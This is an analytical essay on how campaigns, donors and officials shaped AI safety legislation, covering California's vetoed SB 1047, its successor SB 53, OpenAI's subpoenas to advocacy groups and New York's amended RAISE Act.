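*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) found large errors in politicians' estimates of local opinion, whereas Kollman thought officials had a fairly clear idea of which positions were popular. The study compared estimates from 3,765 surveys of state legislators and candidates, collected in 2012 and 2014, with polling. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were on nearly every issue. For example, about 84% of people supported background checks for guns, but Democratic politicians put the figure at 53% on average, and Republicans at 42%.

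One possible reason is that conservatives got in touch more often. In districts with a Republican member of Congress, 43% of Republican residents had contacted their member, compared with 30% of Democrats. Republicans made up half of the residents of these districts but 62% of those who had made contact. Broockman and Skovron regard this explanation as tentative, partly because their data on contact covered only Congress and their data on perceptions covered only state politicians. Later research discussed by the Niskanen Center gives less support to a general conservative bias and suggests that elites mostly assume the public agrees with them.

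Officials could easily misjudge public opinion on AI if one side is more likely to contact them. In a district of 100,000 people where 66% want more AI regulation and 12% want less, suppose that 0.2% of the first group and 3% of the second write in. The office gets 132 messages for more regulation and 360 against. An official who treated these messages as a representative sample would think that nearly three-quarters of the district opposed more regulation.

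Better information can correct such mistakes. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted, even though nobody had marched or phoned. This is some of the best evidence for the third view, although a poll from researchers is easier to trust than the rival polls that campaigners commissioned on SB 1047.

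### Why AI bills may be different

Bergan warns that constituents' calls would presumably have less effect on a publicised and polarising issue. Few people in Michigan were following the anti-bullying bill. At least one conservative Christian group opposed it, but there was little campaigning on either side, so a legislator who got 22 calls may have heard almost nothing else about it. A major AI bill attracts trade groups, AI companies, safety organisations and national reporters. Calls for and against such a bill might cancel out, but neither experiment tested that.

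Messages were also scarcer. In 2013 a congressional office typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week, so 22 calls over two weeks would have made up about 1% of its contacts. A governor of California represents 39 million people and has a much larger staff handling his calls.

In both of Bergan's experiments, constituents asked legislators to vote for a bill. The strongest claims for online campaigns are about blocking bills, and it's unclear whether calling to ask for a no vote works as well.

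Some AI bills resemble the Michigan case. The parties had not taken clear positions on bullying, and voters don't yet associate AI safety with either party. A little-known bill in a small state might get no calls until a campaign arranges some. The experiments are a better guide to a bill like that than to SB 1047.

### What ten points would do to a floor vote

Messages from constituents can change a legislator's vote only if the legislator is open to persuasion, and many aren't. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by legislators in ten states with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did.

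Suppose a bill needs 41 votes in the 80-member California Assembly and 14 members are undecided. Each has a 50% chance of voting yes, independently of the others. If an opposing campaign lowers that chance to 40%, the bill loses 1.4 votes on average. How much this matters depends on how many members have already decided how to vote.

| Certain yes votes | Chance of passing without the campaign | Chance of passing with it |
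|---|---|---|
| 38 | 99% | 96% |
| 34 | 60% | 31% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.4% |

The campaign halves the bill's chances in the close case and barely changes them in the others. Real legislators take cues from their leaders and from one another, so their votes would shift together more than this example assumes.

The Senate accepted the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 when it needed 21, so opponents would have had to dissuade nine supporters to block it. Even if all 29 had been open to persuasion, a ten-point effect would have changed about three votes. SB 1047 also passed both houses comfortably before the governor vetoed it.

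If a governor is equally likely to sign or veto a bill, a ten-point effect would cut the chance of a signature from 50% to 40%. A bill with a large majority in the legislature can lose a few votes and still pass, but a signature depends on one person. However, none of these experiments gives a reason to expect a ten-point effect on a governor.

### How to run the experiment on an AI bill

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether constituent contact changes lawmakers' votes on an AI safety bill. In a useful one, researchers would first record which legislators were undecided. They would then randomly assign those legislators to receive no messages, a few calls from real constituents, or several hundred form emails, and have some hear from both sides. They would need to track amendments and committee votes as well as the final vote, because a campaign might weaken a bill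 that still passes.

The main obstacle to measuring this effect is the small number of legislators. Researchers would need almost 400 in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point effect in a simple comparison, and California has only 120. They could pool similar bills from many states or, like Camp and colleagues, study several bills per legislator. Balancing the groups beforehand would reduce the number of legislators needed, but restricting the study to undecided members would make it harder to find enough.

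Even that experiment would leave out the governor, since researchers can't put one person in both groups.

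## What defeated California's SB 1047 in 2024

Software developers, start-up founders and venture capitalists publicly attacked SB 1047 throughout the summer of 2024. The legislature passed the bill in the middle of that campaign, after rewriting several of the clauses that developers objected to, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The campaign's effect on the text is fairly easy to trace. It is harder to trace how the campaign affected the veto, although people who believe that an online revolt can kill an AI safety law usually cite SB 1047.

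### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. He wanted to prevent "critical harms", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes on the same scale by a model acting largely on its own; and comparably grave harms.

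SB 1047 would have required the developer of a large enough model to write a safety plan before training it, test it before release, be able to shut it down, and keep it off the market if the risk of a critical harm was unreasonable. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The bill's details changed a lot before it reached the governor. The table compares the version the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed in the spring, the version the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed in June, and the text after the August amendments, as given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

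| Provision | March | June | After August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned models | Original developer had to guard against dangerous versions made by others | New covered model if fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Same, but only if fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
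| Shutdown | A "kill switch" for models without a safety determination | Training, the model, and modified copies under the developer's control | Training, plus models and copies under the developer's control |
| Safety duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities before training, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Company's certificate | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no perjury clause |
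| Outside audits | Optional | Required before release, from 2028 | Required yearly, from 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | Same as March | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, and only for harm or imminent risk |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Existing state agency and a nine-member board |

In June the Assembly committee's staff estimated that training the most advanced models had taken about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would not have covered any model then on the market.

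The rules on modified models caused the most difficulty for open-weight developers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually to suit it to a task. Under the June text, anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model became responsible for the result. Below that level, the original developer stayed responsible, even if a stranger had done the fine-tuning.

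The committee's staff doubted that this was workable. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure. OpenAI had indicated that 50 to 100 examples could start to change a model's behaviour. That is roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. A company can watch what customers do to a model it keeps on its own servers, but Meta could not do that with a model people had already downloaded.

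The August text reduced the problem by excluding harms that the developer's work did not cause or "materially" enable. It also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, but the wording is awkward, and a copy fine-tuned for less seems to fall outside the bill's definitions. It is unclear whether a court would have read it that way.

### Trade groups first, then start-ups

The first opponents were trade associations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that groups representing the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February. Nine associations were on the register for the April hearing, and CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. The Senate still passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May.

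Most of the online anger came after that vote, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). In June the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, started a petition. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote a letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees, and more than 130 founders signed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned through podcasts, social media and a website. Meta and Google also sent letters, and open-source programmers put their objections to Wiener at a town hall at GitHub, the code-sharing site. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all publish open software or models, jointly criticised the bill. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition that includes IBM and Meta, also criticised it.

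Well-known researchers gave the opponents some authority. Fortune (2024) named Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford among the critics. In August Li published an article arguing that the bill would badly damage open-source AI. Members of Congress then opposed the bill in writing, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, in a statement. Both relied on Li's article, according to a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Neither mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

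Once the bill reached Newsom, opponents used a page hosted by GitHub to collect signatures calling for a veto. The *Open Letter* had 228 entries in mid-September. At least four people appear twice, and six employees of the start-up Kindo account for nine entries. Three signatories worked for Andreessen Horowitz or its crypto arm, five for a think tank called the Abundance Institute, and one for the Chamber of Progress. But the list also includes professors at Berkeley and Stanford, doctoral students and engineers from large companies. The signatories were a mixture of investors, lobbyists and people who used open models in their work, and most gave their affiliations openly, so the letter wasn't astroturf.

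The letter also drew few people for a revolt that supposedly stopped a law. Wikipedia's internal debate about the SOPA blackout drew more than eight times as many. But the letter was only one part of the campaign against SB 1047, and nobody seems to have published a count of calls or emails to Newsom's office.

### The supporters' letters

Supporters campaigned in much the same way. The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred of the union's members. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, complained that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk and just disliked AI. There is no sign that anyone paid the actors, though a hostile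 observer could call them a rented crowd.

Employees of AI companies took more of a risk. In June, current and former staff, mainly from OpenAI, asked in an open letter for better protection for people who report dangers. The Assembly privacy committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with three paragraphs from that letter. It also recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which Wiener added, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom about the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

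OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so current employees who backed it were publicly contradicting their employers. They risked more than a founder does by asking for less regulation of his own industry, which made their support a stronger sign of sincerity. Newsom vetoed the bill even though Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. If officials mainly respond to sincere effort and public opinion, he should have been inclined to sign, unless he thought few voters would remember his decision.

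### Jail, start-ups and open source

Each side accused the other of misdescribing the bill. In the best-known example, Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) called this categorically false in his 1 July reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Developers could go to prison only for perjury, which means knowingly lying to the government under oath, and not for an honest mistake about what a model might do.

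Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered a month later with a much narrower argument than Y Combinator's. It argued that company officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody can measure, and could fear prosecution for leaving one out. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but its point that swearing to a forecast is uncomfortable is reasonable. The August amendments soon made the question moot by removing the perjury clause.

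Wiener replied to concerns about start-ups that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the version it was discussing set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models. This omission mattered less than it sounds, because the fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost around $30 million if 10²⁶ cost $100 million.

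The firm then made two weaker claims. It wrote that practically anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, but the June text put the main duties on people who had trained such a model or fine-tuned one above a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It also cited at least three existing models above that figure as a sign of how fast the law would spread, but those models had used that much computing in their original training, for which the threshold was 10²⁶.

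The open-source dispute is less one-sided. Opponents called the shutdown duty a de facto ban on open models, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener answered that the duty applied only to models in the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The amendment had not made it clear, because the June text limited the duty to "controlled" copies for modified versions but omitted that word for the original model. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the omission, and the August text added the word.

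Wiener also understated the state's powers. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but the June text also allowed action over an imminent threat to public safety. According to the news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, until the August changes the state could have punished companies for breaking the rules even if no harm occurred.

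The two sides never settled whether the bill would drive companies away. Wiener maintained that it applied to anyone doing business in California, so moving to Texas would achieve nothing. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such wording, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, told Newsom in a note on the veto page that his company had already begun moving its offices out of the state. That could have worried Newsom even if Wiener was right, since a company that misunderstood the bill might still leave.

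### How the campaign changed the text

Developers did get changes to the bill. The Assembly committee's staff called the shutdown duty a source of "constant consternation for the open-source community" and redrafted it. The committee also reserved a seat on the new board for a member of that community. By then the Chamber of Commerce, which still opposed the bill, admitted that earlier amendments were "important steps" toward meeting open-source concerns.

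The committee's staff explained open-source developers' worries indirectly, by quoting the Chamber of Commerce. The register for that hearing lists 19 opponents, including associations for land title companies and fuel retailers, but not Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator or any organisation of open-source developers. Online anger may have made the subject hard to ignore, but a trade association with staff in Sacramento put the complaint into a form that a committee could use.

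The same committee also strengthened the bill in June, just after the online campaign had taken off. It made optional audits compulsory, abolished an exemption for developers who could show in advance that a model was safe, and stated plainly that developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee's staff do not seem to have been frightened by the campaign. They wrote that the bill had generated "misconception" and that the open-source community could "rest easy".

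The August amendments moved the bill further towards the industry's position, and several closely match the requests in Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August. The firm had objected to the perjury clause, the missing cost floor, the shutdown wording, the vagueness of "reasonable assurance" and the risk that competitors would obtain safety documents through public records requests. Within weeks, amendments addressed all five objections, including by exempting the safety documents from the public records law.

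Other companies had also asked for changes, so the amendments may not have been a response to the firm alone. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* describes them as an effort to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google, with some suggestions from Anthropic. Anthropic had made its support conditional on abolishing the Frontier Model Division, among other changes, and Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator in July that he was open to that. He had also promised from the start to keep start-ups out of the bill. Because he wanted the bill to pass, he had reason to fix bad drafting even without public pressure.

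The concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" in a letter quoted in *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Most other critics continued to oppose the bill, and a month after the amendments, several signatories of the veto letter were still telling the governor that it would kill open source. In Wolton's model, a sponsor weakens a bill to avoid a public campaign, but Wiener faced one even after weakening his.

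### What the legislature did

Judging by its votes, the legislature slowed down little during the campaign. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) list the committee votes, and the latter also gives the final floor votes.

| 2024 | Campaigners | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | Large companies' trade groups oppose the bill | Senate passes it, 32–1 (21 May); Newsom warns against over-regulation |
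| June | Y Combinator letter; Chamber of Progress petition; AI employees' open letter | Assembly privacy committee approves, 8–0 |
| July | Wiener rebuts Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz | Assembly judiciary committee approves, 9–1 |
| August | Andreessen Horowitz replies; Li, members of Congress and Pelosi oppose; Anthropic's letter to Newsom | Appropriations approves with amendments, 11–3; Assembly passes it, 48–16; Senate agrees, 30–9 |
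| September | Laboratory employees' letter; GitHub-hosted veto letter | Newsom vetoes it (29 September) |

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine, while support fell from 32 to 30. The campaign may have given some senators who had not voted in May a reason to vote no.

The Assembly vote was possibly closer than the table suggests. Ghaffary (2024) reported the result that night as 41 to 9, and 41 is the minimum a bill needs. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* described the bill as having "squeaked by". Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call if this doesn't change the outcome, which probably explains how 41 became 48. Perhaps seven members chose to wait until their support no longer mattered, which would suggest they felt some pressure, but they may just have been out of the room.

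The bill survived every stage in the legislature, including the suspense file in August. Nancy Pelosi's opposition did not stop it, although Democrats controlled both houses. Its opponents could then defeat it only by persuading the governor to veto it.

Overriding Newsom's veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. In the final vote on the bill, supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly, so the veto would have stood even if everyone had voted the same way again.

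### Reading the veto message

In his veto message, Newsom does not mention open source, or the kill switches, perjury and fine-tuning that had dominated the online argument for four months. If the developers had changed his mind, he would have had good reason to thank them for pointing out the danger.

The argument's absence from the formal message does not prove that it had no influence on Newsom. On 17 September, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open source, so he knew the argument and was willing to repeat it to an industry audience. He may have left it out of the message because the August amendments had weakened the argument, or because it was never his main concern.

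Newsom adopts the idea that the state should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. He objects that the bill ignores whether a system operates in a high-risk setting and applies strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition made the same complaint in June, writing that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Andreessen Horowitz argued that regulation normally begins when a company offers a product to consumers. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who signed the veto letter, asked the governor to "regulate use cases". Because trade groups, investors and academics all made this argument, Newsom's use of it doesn't show who persuaded him.

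Newsom's other main objection, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, did not suit the investors and open-source developers who had spent the summer demanding guarantees that the law would not apply to small models. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone holds the view Newsom expressed. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

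He also rejected some of his allies' arguments. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, but Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". Andreessen Horowitz considered the bill unnecessary because existing laws already banned weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. Newsom disagreed that there was "no problem here to solve" and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

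The clearest sign of Governor Newsom's priorities may be near the top of his veto message. Before criticising the bill, he points out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and describes himself as a steward of that industry. He had expressed a similar concern in May at a symposium on generative AI. According to The Markup, he said California could end up in a "perilous position" if it were to "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object", though he added that the state had "an obligation to lead".

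### Four explanations for the veto

The developers' online campaign against SB 1047 grew quickly in the four months before the veto, and Newsom repeated its main argument in public. But he had already warned about over-regulation at a symposium in May, before Y Combinator's letter and before any mass revolt by developers. Open-source advocates spoke at the same symposium, so they may have influenced him early on. Campaigners also borrowed arguments from the governor. Evan Zimmerman, a founder who signed the letter asking for a veto, told Newsom that it was too early for such a bill, "as you've said in your own words".

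If the revolt was decisive, there must be a reason it worked on Newsom and not on the legislators. One possible reason is that a governor answers for the whole state's economy and tax revenue, while a legislator answers to one district, so founders threatening to leave may have worried Newsom more. But that explanation relies on the economic threat, which a few large companies could have made privately, without an online campaign.

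Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to SB 1047, gives the fullest account of the theory that investor money defeated the bill. Its account comes largely from anonymous supporters of the bill. It says the investor Ron Conway, a major donor to Newsom and a close ally, "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. In 2021, Conway helped organise the technology industry against an attempt to remove Newsom from office and personally gave $200,000 to oppose it. The blog also mentions the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator. In its view, Andreessen Horowitz got most of the attention online but may not have had the most influence.

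This explanation fits the timing well, because donors with access needed to reach only one person before the end of September, without persuading a committee or organising mass emails. It also fits the experiment in which congressional offices were much more willing to meet donors. But a long friendship between a politician and a donor is consistent with almost any decision, and nobody has produced a record of Conway asking for a veto or of Newsom agreeing to one. The two men could also have agreed about the technology industry, in which case the donations would explain their friendship but not the bill's failure.

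**Party leaders.** Pelosi and the members of Congress spoke out in mid-August, as the bill was heading for the floor. Their statements did not stop Democrats in the Assembly from passing it, but they may have mattered more to Newsom. A Democratic governor who vetoes a Democratic senator's bill risks looking subservient to big companies, and that risk is smaller if the party's former Speaker has already called the bill a mistake. That would make the veto politically easier without causing it. The blog also repeats speculation about Pelosi's investments and her family's political plans, but offers no evidence for it.

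Governor Newsom had his own reasons to veto SB 1047, regardless of any campaign against it. The AI industry is important to California's economy, he had already promised to protect the state's lead, and the harms the bill was meant to prevent had not happened yet. Voters could blame him if he signed it and companies left. He could also veto it and still claim to be tough on AI, because he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. On the day of the veto, he announced a group of expert advisers, including Li, whose report later informed SB 53, the lighter law he signed in 2025.

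This explanation accounts for the most evidence: Newsom's remarks in May, the opening of his veto message, his refusal to endorse the opponents' more extreme claims and his willingness to sign a milder bill a year later. But "he did what suited him" can explain any decision a politician makes, and what suited Newsom depended partly on donors, founders and party leaders.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. Newsom was already wary of the bill by May. Investors and large companies had the access to reinforce his doubts, and Pelosi made a veto politically easier. The developers gave all of them a more appealing argument than the expense to companies, because a student who depends on free models is easier to defend than a venture capital fund. Newsom would probably still have vetoed the bill without the developers' opposition. He seems much more likely to have signed it if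 there had been no organised opposition at all, including from companies and investors, since a governor rarely has a reason to veto a popular bill that nobody is complaining about.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The process that led to the veto message must have left other records, and the most useful would be an early recommendation from Newsom's staff. If they advised a veto in late August, before the GitHub-hosted letter existed, the letter cannot have been the cause. If they first recommended signing and changed their advice in mid-September, the calls and meetings in between would deserve close attention.

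Calendars and phone records could show whether and when Conway, Hoffman, Pelosi or executives from OpenAI, Google and Meta spoke to Newsom. A meeting alone would prove little, because supporters presumably got meetings too. A phrase or objection that first appeared in a draft of the veto message soon after a particular conversation would be stronger evidence. The complaint about smaller models would be worth tracing, since so few people had raised it.

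Logs of messages to the governor's office would test the developer explanation. They would show whether programmers made a few hundred calls or tens of thousands, and how many people asked Newsom to sign. If supporters' messages outnumbered opponents' and he vetoed the bill anyway, the number of messages can't have decided the outcome.

Researchers could also examine Newsom's decisions on the many other bills he considered that month, some of which the same donors and companies must have opposed. The case for investor influence would be much stronger if he usually vetoed bills that Conway disliked, including ones that programmers had not posted about. If he vetoed only those that had also caused an uproar online, that would strengthen the case for the developers' influence.

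## Whether campaigners carried the safety laws that passed

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Economic Security California Action sponsored both, and so did Encode, a youth-led non-profit that Sneha Revanur founded to press for AI laws. On the day of the signing, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited a "multi-year campaign of advocacy". But the same groups had failed to get SB 1047 signed, so their campaigning can't fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53.

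### What changed in California after the veto

The bill itself changed most between SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its supervisory board. He narrowed SB 53 further after the Assembly privacy committee approved one version by 10 votes to 0. These amendments raised the revenue at which the full duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' risk assessments of models they use internally confidential.

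The amendments also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that have already caused harm. If someone steals a model's weights (its trained parameters), the developer has to tell the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. An AI safety expert told the San Francisco Public Press that developers should report such a theft immediately. The newspaper tried to find out who had asked for the cuts, but Wiener did not respond to its records request and legislative officials declined to release the documents. Anthropic, which endorsed the final bill, had spent $200,000 lobbying on it.

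Newsom also had his own experts' advice by then. The working group he set up after the veto, which Fei-Fei Li led with two other academic and policy leaders, published its final report in June 2025. It favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which SB 53 includes. The report presumably made signing easier, since Newsom could describe the law as the product of a process he had started.

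However, the legislature departed from the report in places. The working group emphasised independent evaluation, but Wiener gave up the audits. The group also cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered, but SB 53 has a revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning in opposing the bill.

The companies' attitude changed too. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, Anthropic welcomed that SB 53 left out the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It added that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Such a law is much easier for companies to support, and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

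Supporters did campaign. More than 20 technology and youth-safety groups, which Encode had helped bring together, wrote to Newsom that similar basic guardrails could have made social media safer for children. That argument linked a forecast about AI to a harm many parents believed they had already seen.

### Why the open-source revolt did not return

No organisation of open-source developers appears on the Assembly committee's list of SB 53's opponents, but that proves little by itself because none appeared on the list for SB 1047 in June 2024 either. The committee's commentary is more informative, because its staff noted open-source developers' alarm in 2024 but recorded no such complaint a year later. The trade groups did raise open-source models in their letter, asking the legislature to say that developers aren't responsible for models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified.

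Developers also don't seem to have organised a petition against SB 53 like the one asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. They had little reason to. SB 53 has no shutdown duty, a student who adapts a free model falls far below its thresholds, and it would have been hard to find a clause supporting the claim that it "bans open source".

The opponents on record in New York and Illinois were also mainly trade associations and investor-backed groups. So none of the three successful bills faced an online revolt on the scale of 2024, and they don't show whether supporters could have beaten one. Legislators mostly avoided such a revolt by changing what the bills required.

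### OpenAI's subpoenas

While Encode was working on SB 53, it was also in a separate fight with OpenAI. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, a strong critic of OpenAI, reproduces an account by Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought him a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents, as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and Encode's communications with Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said that none existed.

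OpenAI also wanted all of Encode's documents about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, got a similar subpoena in Oklahoma. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), he says OpenAI was in practice demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He wrote that he would have said no if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him.

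OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that there was "quite a lot more to the story" and pointed to Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also says that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard, and that OpenAI never opposed SB 53 but only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, however, reports that the company had publicly fought the bill. OpenAI isn't on the Assembly committee's list of opponents, which gives Kwon some support, though companies can leave open opposition to their trade groups.

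Encode's brief gave OpenAI an understandable reason to ask about Musk's money. The request about SB 53 is harder to justify, unless OpenAI thought Musk was secretly behind the campaign for the bill. Free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which matters to an organisation with three staff. The row can't have helped SB 53 to pass, because Calvin didn't tell the full story until after the bill had passed.

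### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

In New York, trade groups lobbied against the RAISE Act in the legislature and lost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. The table compares that version with the three states' final laws.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
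|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
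| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The difference in the first row matters for companies that have raised billions from investors but sell almost nothing, because the June version would have covered them. It would also have covered companies that train a smaller model on a large model's outputs to give it similar abilities, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did.

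Governor Hochul of New York could wait until the end of the year to decide on the RAISE Act, so both sides had about six months to persuade her. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, did much of the public campaigning against the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One contract provided for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach. The group's Google advertisements about the bill cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

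Supporters appeared to be winning the public argument. They had sent 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about the bill, and a poll found 84% of New Yorkers in favour.

The American Prospect reports that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul. Conway had opposed the bill for months. But the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, had also co-hosted a fundraiser for her, which raised nearly $250,000. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes her spokesperson as saying that donations have "no impact on government decisions". Since both sides raised money for her, fundraising alone is a weak explanation for what she did.

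Hochul opened the negotiations in December with her near-copy of SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), legislators took this as a final offer, and people close to the talks thought a veto was likely because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy.

The two sides reached a deal in time for Hochul to sign on 19 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what the legislators won back besides the 72-hour deadline. Companies must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and their safety plans must explain how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as in Hochul's draft. The state will set up an office to oversee AI developers.

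The deadline is a limited win because the amended law copies California's definition of an incident, so the 72 hours usually start only after someone has been hurt. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The June version would have required a report as soon as a developer had clear evidence of increased danger. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, wrote it that way to close what he saw as a loophole in California's law. He said of the governor's office, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that".

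This looks like successful inside lobbying on the bill's content. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress didn't get the veto they asked for, but definitions and penalties that few voters would ever read moved a long way towards the industry's position. Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during negotiations. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, opposed the original bill but accepted the amended one, according to Newsday (2026).

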